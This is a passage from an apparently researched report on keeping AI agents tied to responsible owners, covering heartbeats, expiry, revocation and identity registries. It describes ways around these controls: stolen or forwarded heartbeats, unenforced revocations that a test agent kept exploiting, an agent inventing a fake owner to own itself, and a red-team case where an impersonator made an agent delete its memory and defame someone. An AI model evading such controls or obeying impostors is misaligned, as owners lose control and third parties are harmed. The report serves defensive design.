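Because the scheme fails closed, lost heartbeats can stop agents that should keep running. Deochake simulated 100 child agents over 100 periods in which the network randomly dropped 10% of heartbeats, and found that services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts.

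That is fifteen times the rate given by Deochake's own formula. A child loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row, and at a 10% loss rate the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The difference is probably due to children that missed their first heartbeat and had no older one to fall back on. Out of 100 children, about ten would start this way. Including them raises the expected rate to 0.12%, close to the measured figure. At 30% loss, the same calculation gives 1.20%, compared with the 1.24% Deochake measured.

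If this explanation is right, most of the false cut-offs happened at the start, and a long-running agent would have a rate nearer 0.01%. A day has 8,640 ten-second periods, so each agent would still be refused almost once a day, for about ten seconds. A loss rate of 10% is extreme for machines in the same data centre, but real networks often lose messages in bursts, and Deochake notes that about 40 seconds without delivery would freeze an entire group of healthy agents.

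Raising the maximum age makes these cut-offs rarer but lengthens the exposure window. At 10% loss, the false refusal rate was 1.11% with a maximum age of 10 s and 0.15% with a maximum age of 30 s.

### Ways around the bound

A thief who copies the parent's private heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. The owner must then reach every service and tell it to stop trusting the key, which is the kind of network-dependent revocation that heartbeats were meant to avoid. Deochake proposes keeping the key in a sealed hardware enclave. This protects against someone who breaks into the parent's software, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to free the agent from leaving the enclave running.

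Stealing a child's key is less useful. In Deochake's test, a thief with a child's key and its latest heartbeat lost access 13.2 s after the parent stopped. But while the parent was running, the services accepted both the thief and the real child.

A slow clock on the service matters more than a fast one. If the clock runs 30 s slow, the exposure window grows from 40 s to 70 s. If it runs fast, heartbeats look older than they are, and healthy agents lose access too early. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in leases, where a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server.

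A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance for children that expect to be offline. A child with an hour's supply can outlast its parent by about an hour, which is no better than giving it a one-hour token. Even a reserve of three ten-second heartbeats, which Deochake suggests to handle packet loss, can add 30 s to the window. Deochake argues that this doesn't weaken safety because the owner can still replace the heartbeat key, but the replacement works only once it reaches the services.

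The design also has a weakness when a parent wants to stop only one child. Deochake's method is to stop sending heartbeats to that child while still sending them to its siblings. But all the children get the same heartbeat, so the excluded child can pass all four checks if a sibling gives it a copy. This is quite likely with one of the delivery methods Deochake supports, in which agents forward heartbeats to one another.

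Finally, services have to adopt the scheme. Deochake suggests giving access tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat check will cut them short. A service that accepted the token but ignored the heartbeat would let an orphaned agent in for up to a day, longer than an ordinary one-hour token would allow. Heartbeats would not limit the hobbyist's agent at its mailbox unless Google checked them.

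### A running program is not an attentive owner

All these problems have possible technical fixes. A more basic limitation is that a heartbeat shows only that the parent program is running, not that any person is responsible for it.

Suppose the hobbyist divides the lens business among three sub-agents, which answer email, buy postage and watch prices. An orchestrator, the program that directs them, signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. The hobbyist loses interest on 1 January. By the end of the year the orchestrator has signed about 3.15 million more valid heartbeats. The sub-agents keep their authority as long as the orchestrator has power and a network connection.

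Deochake's scheme lets an operator who is present stop a whole group of agents quickly, as it was designed to do. It also helps if the orchestrator and the owner disappear together, for example when a bankrupt company's server shuts down while its sub-agents are running elsewhere. It doesn't help if the orchestrator is itself an orphan, because the signal can continue without anyone in control.

### Fixed lifespans

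A simpler control is to give each sub-agent a fixed lifespan. The orchestrator might start one with a 30-minute credential that nobody can renew. If the orchestrator crashes, the sub-agent's authority ends within half an hour. This needs no stream of signals, and services that already check expiry dates need no new software.

A fixed lifespan of half an hour takes much longer to end a sub-agent's authority than a 40-second heartbeat does. It also interrupts healthy work that runs longer than half an hour, so the orchestrator has to start a replacement and hand over the unfinished task. But a fixed lifespan still ends a sub-agent's authority if a healthy orchestrator forgets about the sub-agent and keeps broadcasting, whereas a heartbeat would keep that authority alive.

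An orphaned orchestrator can start again with new sub-agents, as it can with Artis's capped tokens. Nelson's expiration scheme suggests a remedy in which every sub-agent inherits a deadline from the program at the top and cannot receive a later one. If only the owner can extend the top program's deadline, the whole group ends when the owner lets that deadline pass. The service that issues credentials has to enforce the inherited deadlines, because an orchestrator that sets its own deadline can change it.

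How far an owner can impose such a limit depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems shared between organisations, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can set lifespans for all its agents and shut down any that overrun. If its agents hand work to another company's agents, it needs that company's agreement, or a shared rule, for the deadline to apply to that work too, and on the open internet there may be nobody to make such an agreement with.

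### A heartbeat from a person

A heartbeat can detect an absent owner only if some part of the signal comes from a human. The key that signs it must be out of the agent's reach, for instance on a phone or a small security device that requires a touch. If the key is on the orchestrator's machine, the orchestrator can sign for the owner.

A touch shows that someone is present, but not that they are thinking about the agent. Owners can also automate the touch, as they can renewals. A less irritating design, borrowed from vigilance controls, would count ordinary work as the signal. An owner who reads the agent's weekly report and answers a question about it shows more attention than one who presses a button, without doing an extra task. The question has to change each time, or a script could answer it.

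The signal can't be frequent because people sleep, fall ill and go on holiday. The permitted gap has to be longer than an ordinary absence. The formula for program heartbeats also applies here, ignoring clock error.

| Signal due every | Missed signals allowed | Longest exposure window | Signals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 40 seconds | 3.15 million |
| 1 day | 3 | 4 days | 365 |
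| 1 week | 2 | 3 weeks | 52 |
| 30 days | 1 | 60 days | 12 |

Only a program can send signals as often as the first row requires. Requiring a daily signal would cut off agents whenever their owners took a week's holiday, unless a deputy could send it. A weekly signal with two misses allowed leaves room for a two-week holiday and seems reasonable for an agent that does modest harm if it runs unattended. An agent that can spend large sums probably needs a daily signal and a deputy.

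One signal can cover all of a person's agents, which takes less work than renewing each agent separately. The company with 10,000 agents needed about 521,000 approvals a year to renew each one weekly. If 1,000 people owned ten agents apiece and each person sent one signal a week, the company would need 52,000 signals a year. But a shared signal shows only that the owner is still around. It would stop if the owner died or resigned, but not if the owner had forgotten one of the agents. To catch forgotten agents, the owner has to consider each agent by name, at least occasionally.

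The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes a version that uses a mechanical timer instead of cryptography. The timer sits on the power supply of a group of AI chips and cuts the power unless a person resets it in time, within a week in one example. A commenter objected that the switch works only on machines that have one, so it can't stop a model that someone has copied elsewhere. The hobbyist could put a similar timer on the home computer's plug. It would stop an abandoned agent even if the household kept paying for electricity, but anyone in the house could bypass it by plugging the computer straight into the wall.

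Signals from a program and a person work better together than either does alone. Deochake's services already have to check a chain of parents, and the owner could be added at the top of it. The owner would sign a weekly permission for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator would sign heartbeats every ten seconds. Services would refuse a sub-agent if its latest heartbeat was more than three periods old or if the owner had missed more than two weekly signals. The owner could then cut off the sub-agents in about 41 seconds by stopping the orchestrator, and they would run for at most three weeks if the owner disappeared without stopping it.

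## Revocation: withdrawing authority before it expires

Unlike expiry and heartbeats, revocation depends on a message from the issuer reaching every service that accepts the credential. If a message is lost, the agent keeps its access to that service. Suppose an owner cuts an agent off from 50 services, and each message has a 99% chance of arriving. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 messages arrive is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

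### Lists, queries and pushed events

The simplest method is to publish a list of what has been revoked. A certificate authority signs a certificate revocation list (CRL) containing the serial numbers of the web certificates it has withdrawn, and browsers download it every few hours or days. A browser will still accept any certificate revoked since its last download. If the network fails, the browser can still use its old copy to reject the certificates listed there. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out that a browser that downloaded the list on a trusted network will also reject a revoked certificate on a hostile one, as long as the certificate was revoked before the download.

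With a live query, the browser uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority about one certificate while the page loads. If no answer comes, the browser has to either refuse the page or show it anyway. Even a successful query can return old information, because the signed answers usually stay valid for several days. A thief can save an answer from before the revocation and present it with the stolen certificate.

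In the third method, the issuer sends a message as soon as it revokes something. Login systems do this through the Shared Signals Framework and a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), both of which the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved in final form in September 2025. A service that wants the messages sets up a stream with the issuer. The issuer then pushes events to the service, or the service polls for them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "session-revoked" event, a signed message that identifies the issuer and the session. The message can also give the reason for the revocation and the time it happened, and the service can use that time to work out how late the message is.

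When a service relies on pushed events, silence can mean either that the network has failed or that there is nothing to report, so the framework lets the service request a test event. Under the OpenID Foundation's *SharedSignals* (2025), an issuer may also set an inactivity timeout, after which it can pause, disable or delete the stream. Accepting pushed events doesn't count as activity, so the service has to contact the issuer's management interface from time to time. The issuer must notify the service if it pauses or disables the stream. According to an issue on the working group's mailing list, the OpenID Foundation's *openid/sharedsignals* (2025), a paused stream keeps events for later, but a disabled one never queues them. If an owner revokes an agent while a stream is disabled, the service will not be notified of the revocation through that stream.

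### What owners did after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a bug announced in April 2014, was the best test of whether people revoke credentials when they should. It was in the "heartbeat" feature of a widely used encryption library, which is unrelated to the agent heartbeats in this report. The bug let attackers read a server's memory, including its private key, without leaving a trace. Operators of affected websites needed to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

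Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked 107,712 certificates that the Heartbleed bug had exposed among the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the bug was announced, operators had replaced 27% of these certificates and revoked less than 13%. The pace was already slowing, and the curve Zhang and colleagues fitted to the data levels off with 83% still unrevoked.

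When website operators replaced certificates because of Heartbleed, they left 60% of the old ones unrevoked, so anyone who had stolen a key could go on impersonating the site. About 4% of the replacements used the same key as before. A fifth of the unrevoked certificates were not due to expire for at least two more years. An agent's owner can easily make the same mistake by giving the agent a new key after a leak and forgetting to revoke the old one.

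Zhang and colleagues attribute the delays in revocation to people, either website operators who didn't report exposed keys or staff at the certificate authorities who didn't enter them. Some 95% of the authorities had signed a fresh revocation list within the previous 24 hours, so the technical system wasn't the main constraint. But the number of websites revoking certificates dropped on each of the three weekends after the announcement. These were mostly websites in active use, and their operators could hardly have missed the emergency.

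### Why browsers let failed checks pass

Even when an operator did revoke a certificate, many browsers would have accepted it. Chrome engineer Adam Langley explains why in two ImperialViolet blog posts, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) and *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). All the major browsers failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when a live query about its status got no answer. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks these queries until the guest logs in, so a browser that failed closed could not have loaded the login page. Failing closed would also have let attackers take down many websites by overloading a single certificate authority's query service.

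But failing open made the check nearly useless. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to the website, and can then usually block the query too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check was also slow, with successful queries taking about 300 milliseconds at the median. Chrome dropped most live queries and began sending browsers a short list of important revocations instead. To defeat such a list, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than block a query briefly during the attack.

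Langley makes one exception, for live checks of a program's signature. These are worthwhile even if they fail open, because someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually doesn't control the victim's network. Similar reasoning applies to many agents. When an agent presents a token to a mail service, any query about the token passes between the service and the issuer, where the person running the agent can't easily interfere. Failing open is then mainly a risk during outages, unless the check runs on that person's own machine.

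The web has since largely given up live queries. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt had closed its service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas's main reason was privacy, because each query reveals to the authority which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Aas added that running the service took up resources that a small organisation could use better elsewhere. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, planned to follow and set the date at 1 May 2026 after customers asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

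Revocation lists have meanwhile improved. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a way to compress every known revocation into about 300 kB of downloads a day, and Firefox updates its list every 12 hours. Chrome's list covers about 1% of the four million revocations. Mozilla includes them all because roughly half have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

Live queries would give the issuer a record of every service a private person's agent uses. Revocation lists avoid this, but a 12-hour delay is very long for an agent that can make several calls a second. A company that issues credentials to its own agents has less reason to worry about privacy, since it is entitled to know where they go.

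### When a revocation is complete

Pushed events are much faster, but the issuer has to know whether they worked. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study this problem for tool gateways, which are programs that intercept agents' tool calls and decide which to allow. A gateway often keeps a local copy of each agent's permissions to avoid asking the issuer every time. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages.

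- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the issuer's system puts a signed message in its queue.
- C2: a receiver, which passes messages on to a group of gateways, acknowledges the message.
- C3: the receiver checks the message and stores it permanently.
- C4: every gateway records that it must refuse the agent, and sends back a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a stated period.

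They call a revocation complete only if C0 holds and every gateway on a fixed list has reached both C4 and C5. Stages C1 to C3 are signs of progress. Someone has to confirm C5 by checking the files or database the agent was trying to change, because a gateway's own report could be wrong.

The main experiment used 16 rented Amazon machines. Eight were gateways, four for each of two receivers, A and B. The other machines included the receivers and Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server. In every round, Keycloak revoked a session, and a test program then tried 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. It sent 113 of the calls to receiver A's gateways and 112 to receiver B's.

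When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. Liu and colleagues then added a firewall rule to receiver B that blocked only its messages to its own gateways. Receiver B still accepted the revocation, acknowledged it to Keycloak and stored it. Its four gateways never received it, so they let through all 112 of their calls, and every call took effect. Once Liu and colleagues removed the rule, the gateways refused every call again. The team ran 30 rounds, rebuilt the whole system on new machines and ran 30 more, with the same result each time.

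The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the total because Liu and colleagues designed the fault to cut off half the gateways. That share is therefore not a typical failure rate, and the experiment does not show how often such faults happen in practice. It does show that Keycloak's records looked the same whether half the gateways or all of them were enforcing the revocation.

A short proof shows that the point holds generally. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In one, every gateway gets the message and refuses the agent. In the other, a single handover fails and one forbidden call goes through. Anyone who sees only those records must give the same verdict on both, so whether they say "complete" or "not complete", they will be wrong about one of them. More acknowledgements from the receivers can't settle whether a revocation is complete.

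Receipts from the gateways help but are not enough, because a receipt can arrive after the damage is done. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The rule that counted a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly reported success in seven cases, and the rule that relied on gateway receipts did so in five. Their full rule made no mistakes, though they had designed the cases themselves.

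The proof does not rule out another solution, which is to make the gateways fail closed. If a gateway must refuse any permission that it hasn't refreshed in the past minute, the issuer knows without a receipt that an unreachable gateway will stop accepting the old permission within about a minute. Expiry and heartbeats provide this guarantee, which is a good reason to use them underneath revocation.

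### A live agent and a missed revocation

Liu and colleagues tested what an agent would do with access it should have lost. They gave ten file and database tasks to an existing test agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and revoked its access just after its first tool call, before it had seen the result.

| | Gateway enforced the revocation | Revocation stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
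| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls is partly due to the agent's own behaviour. It usually gave up within a call or two of a refusal, but when it met no refusal, it kept working and made about 19 more calls per run. Nothing in the second set of runs told the agent that its authority had been withdrawn. The agent was weak, completing only four of 60 tasks across the whole experiment, and a more capable one might have done more with the same access.

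Keycloak had already marked the message as delivered, so it would not send it again. In a related test, a receiver could pick up a waiting revocation by polling for new events, but polling would not bring back one that a receiver had already acknowledged. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a revocation pending until the gateways confirm that they are enforcing it.

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways, with 20% of the paths blocked. In the best design, the issuer pushed revocations to the gateways, which could also get them from one another or from a shared log. This design let through an average of 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways only polled a log. With half the paths blocked, it still let through fewer than two, but it needed more messages than the limit they had set in advance, which they report as a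 failure. Live queries needed 600 messages per gateway, compared with eight for the best design, and wrongly turned away a fifth of legitimate work if they failed closed. Heartbeats also failed the comparison, partly because they leave no record that a particular revocation took effect, though that may not matter to an owner who only wants the agent to stop.

### Revoking an agent's sub-agents

Revoking an agent achieves little if the sub-agents it authorised keep working. How hard it is to revoke them too depends on how they got their credentials. In OAuth token exchange, an agent requests a narrower token from a central server to give to a sub-agent. Because the server issues each of these tokens, it can record how they are related and cancel them together, but the request adds a delay whenever an agent delegates a task.

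Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent create a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting anyone, so the issuer may not know that the sub-agent exists. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because an owner who revokes the first agent has no clear way to extend the revocation down the chain of tokens, which other agents may have delegated further.

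Services could solve part of the problem if every token included identifiers for all the grants above it. A service would refuse a sub-agent as soon as any of those identifiers appeared on its revocation list, even if the issuer had no record of the sub-agent. This would avoid the weakness of Nelson's "extermination", in which each machine has to pass the order on to the next. But the service would still have to receive the list and check it.

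Pushed events reach only services that have already set up a stream. If a sub-agent finds a new supplier's website and starts using it with a delegated token, the supplier will not receive a revocation unless it has set up a stream with the issuer. The standard also does not require a service to confirm that it acted on an event. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out the minimum that compatible systems must support. For session revocation, it requires the event and a reason for it, but no report on enforcement. The profile is still a draft. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review. The revision would be a natural time to add a requirement to confirm enforcement.

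### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell revocation for agents as a "kill switch". Okta, which sells login and identity management to companies, describes a manual procedure in its product documentation. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the server that authorises it. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

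Okta's switch has no automatic trigger. For a faster response, Okta tells customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff, and it lists automatic triggers as a future feature. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, completing the procedure gets a company to C0. What happens after that depends on the services that accept the agent's tokens.

Companies also have reasons to hesitate before revoking an agent's authority. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), Bhakti Pitre, a vice-president at the business software company ServiceNow, argues for a graded response. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause. If an attacker has tricked an agent allowed to give 10% discounts into giving 100%, she would cut it off at once, but she wants the company to know first which business processes depend on it. That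 is sensible for an agent with an owner. If the agent is orphaned, the person who knew what depended on it may have left, and an administrator who is unsure may decide that leaving it alone is safer.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves its identity in place. South warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its standing with other services, which somebody could later use to reactivate it. South recommends deleting the identity when the agent is retired and notifying every connected service.

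### Nobody to send the order

All of these systems begin with a decision to revoke. After Heartbleed, website operators left most of the exposed certificates unrevoked, despite a public warning, clear instructions and a strong interest in acting. An absent owner gets no warning, and would not read it if one came. Automatic alerts only partly make up for this, because they detect misbehaviour, and an orphaned agent may be doing exactly what its owner told it to do.

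A company can use an employee's departure as the trigger for revoking their agents' authority. Many employers already link their staff records to their login systems, so that an employee who leaves loses access without anyone having to remember each account. South describes experimental work to give agents similar records that name their owners. If an owner resigned, the company's software could then suspend their agents or assign them to someone else. This works only if the company outlasts the employee's involvement with the agent and someone has registered the agent.

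The hobbyist has no personnel department to revoke the agent's access, and if the agent answers buyers politely and pays for its postage, nobody else has a reason to ask Google to close its mailbox.

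## Identity schemes that name a responsible owner

Anyone who wants an owner to stop an agent must first find the owner. A buyer cheated by the hobbyist's agent sees only an email address. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that when an AI system malfunctions, it may be unclear whom to contact to shut it down. The paper proposes identifiers similar to an aircraft's tail number, which leads an investigator to a particular aeroplane and its history. An agent's identifier should also lead to a person or company responsible for it.

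### How an identifier leads to an owner

A complete scheme has five steps, though many proposals cover only some of them.

1. The owner registers the agent. A registry checks who the owner is and stores the owner's details next to an identifier for the agent.
2. The agent gets a private key, and the registry records the matching public key.
3. The owner signs a statement of delegation, which names the agent's key, lists what the agent may do and gives an end date.
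4. The agent identifies itself to a service. The service sends a random number, the agent signs it, and the service checks both this signature and the owner's.
5. If something goes wrong, the service sends the identifier to the registry and asks for the owner.

Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the service, which encrypted connections prevent. An attacker could also forge an ID in somebody else's name, but the issuer's signature exposes the forgery. Finally, an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The fresh signature in step 4 guards against this, because copying an ID doesn't give the attacker the key needed to sign.

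*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a statement of delegation, which should let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The statement would use OAuth and could link the agent to the person through an email account, an employer's login or a stronger form of digital identity. The cryptography is equally sound in each case, but a free email address may not be traceable to anyone.

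A valid signature also shows only that someone used the key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key doesn't reveal who operates the agent or which code is running. It proposes a biometric check on the operator and a cryptographic proof of which program is running. But a biometric check done only once can't show whether the operator is still around a year later.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines the identity with an expiry date. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the model can't read them. The owner signs a "mandate" with a passkey, the kind of login key people unlock on a phone with a fingerprint or PIN. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there and when its permission ends. Each service checks the mandate before issuing an access token, so the mandate ties the agent to its owner as well as identifying it.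 Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

### The state of the standards

Few agents have an identity that can be traced to an owner. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use a person's credentials. When an agent uses a person's login, the service's log shows that person, whether or not they did anything. In the OpenID white paper, South recommends access tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it.

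Registration doesn't guarantee a named owner either. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, an agent's software could register itself with a new service automatically and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets agents sign their requests to websites, but the signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, so the website would still have to ask the platform who the owner is. If the agent runs on the hobbyist's own computer, there is no such platform to ask.

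Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. An IETF draft called AIMS describes credentials that carry two identities and rules for managing an agent over its life, but its security sections were unfinished. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper without guidance on implementation, and had launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative only that February.

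Some registries leave the owner out on purpose. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, gives each agent a permanent identifier and treats human operators as optional. Public look-ups never return an operator's contact details. The people who run the registry cannot withdraw an identity, and retiring one requires a signature from a key enrolled for the agent. An owner who controls the machine could presumably sign, but a court or the owner's heirs might not be able to.

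Drake proposes that the registry record only that an agent is the same one as before, leaving each service to decide whether to deal with it. A service could then recognise an agent that misbehaved last year, but wouldn't know whom to contact about it.

### A number plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that links an agent to its owner without making the owner's name public. It came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The owner registers the agent with a third-party registry, and the agent receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a number plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but other parties can ask the registry to trace it to a person or company. "Pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier, so the hobbyist's mail provider and bank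 could not match their records to profile the owner.

The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through, the company that provides the agent, the owner, and what the agent may do and who approved it. A service may ignore identity, confirm only that the agent has an identifier, or ask for parts of the profile. A shop selling a $5 map might not check at all, while a bank asked to move a large sum might ask for the owner's name. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

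This privacy makes it harder to link an agent's actions across platforms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests using IDs to detect incidents in which one agent harms people on several platforms, but if each platform sees a different identifier, only the registry can connect the reports. The registry then holds a record of who runs which agents and which platforms they use, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. South also sees a conflict between accountability and privacy. Cryptographic proofs could let an agent show that it has permission without revealing whose agent it is, but fitting them into existing standards is still difficult.

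Hadfield and colleagues worry about attacks that nobody can trace. Investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to OpenAI. But a future attacker might cover their tracks, or an agent without an owner might move to a poorly monitored host. Neither the attacker's agents nor the ownerless agent is likely to register honestly, so the registry would help mainly by giving services a reason to distrust unregistered agents.

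The comparison with number plates also has limits. The law requires drivers to have plates, whereas this design could start without legislation. The published outline also sets no deadline for owners to renew their registrations, so an entry could still name someone who died years ago. A renewal date that only the owner could extend would fix this.

### When a sponsor leaves

An employer can require registration for any agent that uses its systems. South lists products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which manage agents with approval and audit procedures similar to those for staff. The employer can also require each agent's directory entry to name a human sponsor, an employee who answers for the agent.

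The rule for when the sponsor leaves matters most for the tether. If the directory suspends the agent, anyone who still needs it has to come forward. If the directory passes the agent to the sponsor's manager, the agent keeps working, but the manager may have no idea what it is for. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 agents, 1,000 lose their owners each year. If 50 managers inherit them all, each receives 20 a year. After five years, the directory would show no orphans, but each manager would be the official sponsor of 100 agents that somebody else set up, or fewer if some had been retired.

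Guidance for companies often says the goal is "traceable identity", the ability to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with whose permission. The company with 50 managers could fully meet that standard even if nobody paid attention to the agents.

South advises against tying an agent too closely to one user's workflow and wants standard procedures for transferring ownership. That makes sense for an agent that runs the payroll. A reasonable compromise would be to transfer the agent to a new sponsor for 30 days, then suspend it unless that sponsor has written down what it is for. Naming a whole team as sponsor means the agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves, but each member can assume that a colleague is monitoring it.

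### Copies and mergers

Passports and fingerprints work partly because a person has only one body, but an agent can have thousands of copies. Chan and colleagues therefore attach each ID to an instance, which is roughly a single chat session. If an agent starts others, their IDs should link back to it, so that an investigator who finds one agent sending propaganda to one voter can trace the whole campaign. Hadfield and colleagues want similar links between agents, in a system that can handle agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

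A family tree records only the copies that somebody reports. A thief who copies the hobbyist's disk gets an agent with the same identifier and, if the key was on the disk, the same key. According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody can ensure that an agent is unique without tying it to hardware. If the key never leaves a security chip, the copy can't sign anything.

Ganesan adds a counter that goes up with every signature, in case someone clones a key anyway. If a service last received number 41, a clone can sign in with 42. When the original then also sends 42, the number hasn't risen, so the service revokes the credential. The clone gets at least one session before this happens. If the original has stopped running, it never sends a duplicate number, so this check doesn't catch the clone.

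Mergers are harder to handle. Suppose the hobbyist's agent and a postage company's agent combine their memories and keys into one program. That program can pass every check designed for either agent, and a service that looks only at keys can't detect the change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of an agent's model and comparing its behaviour over time to detect a swapped model. But owners also change models for ordinary reasons, so a service would need some way to tell an upgrade from a takeover. The simplest rule may be to treat a merged agent as a new one, which an owner has to register with a new key. As with copies, this relies on someone reporting the merger.

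### Straw owners

An ID can also lead to a straw owner, who lends a name, usually for money, while someone else controls the agent. Ramil and colleagues worry about owners who deny responsibility for their agents, and a signed delegation is good evidence against such a denial. It is equally good evidence against a straw owner's denial, because the straw owner did sign, but it identifies the wrong person.

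If a straw owner accepts $500 to sign for 1,000 agents, each signature costs only 50 cents. The two strictest of Drake's tiers require a separate certified security device for each identity. At $50 a device, the devices for 1,000 identities would cost $50,000. That might deter someone who wants a swarm of fake agents, but it would not deter someone who needs only one.

The named owner may also be a company with no assets. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners put up collateral in advance, so that victims could claim it even if the owner had vanished. A registry could also test whether owners control their agents by occasionally asking them to pause the agents within a day. A straw owner would have to get the real controller to do it, and an owner who had died would fail the test.

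### Owners who die

Hu and Fangting have worked out the most detailed scheme for handling an owner's death. Their work is speculative design. They tested their fictional standard on paper, playing both attacker and defender in dialogue with language models. Their results are arguments about what could go wrong, with no data on how often it would.

Hu and Fangting describe an invented standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a death register records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property. Hu and Fangting chose inheritance because nobody can switch off an agent on the kind of blockchain they imagine.

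They then attack the scheme in several ways.

- False death: thieves bribe the people who certify deaths, and the system hands a living owner's agents to them.
- Suppressed death: someone blocks the report of a real death, and whoever holds the owner's keys goes on collecting what the agents earn.
- Induced death: a valuable agent changes hands automatically when a particular person dies, which gives the heir a motive for murder.
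- A fake owner: the agent pays people to pass identity checks for it, invents an owner on paper and names a wallet of its own as the heir. When the real owner dies, the agent inherits itself.

To guard against false reports of an owner's death, Hu and Fangting require several independent witnesses with money at stake, a delay before any transfer, and a period in which the owner can object. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), another speculative design, proposes agents that start work after their owner dies and carry out the owner's wishes indefinitely. A false report of death would start such an agent too early, so the protocol lets any authenticated sign of life from the owner override all other evidence.

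These safeguards don't solve the problem of fake owners. Any check that an owner is human can be strengthened, but Hu and Fangting argue that an agent that can pass it can own itself. Compliance is also voluntary on an open blockchain, so an agent can ignore the standard.

Several of these attacks are less rewarding if an owner's death stops the agent instead of transferring it. Someone who fakes a death can then interrupt the agent but can't steal it, and nobody gains an agent by killing its owner. Hiding a death achieves little if the owner must keep renewing the agent's authority, because the authority then lapses without anyone having to prove the death. A fake owner is still a threat because it could renew the agent's authority forever.

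Naming a successor in advance, as Bucci and colleagues propose, is still the better option for an agent that other people rely on. The successor could prove their identity to the registry while the owner is alive to confirm the choice.

### An agent has to recognise its owner

All these checks are meant to help a service identify the agent and its owner. The agent also has to tell its owner from a stranger, or anyone could take it over by claiming to be the owner.

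In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email and chat accounts and broad control of their own machines in February 2026, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher changed their display name on a chat service to that of an agent's owner. In a conversation where the researcher had already aroused suspicion, the agent noticed that the underlying account was different and refused to comply. In a new private conversation, it accepted the false name and followed instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give the impostor administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner got the agent to send its contacts a false and defamatory warning about someone.

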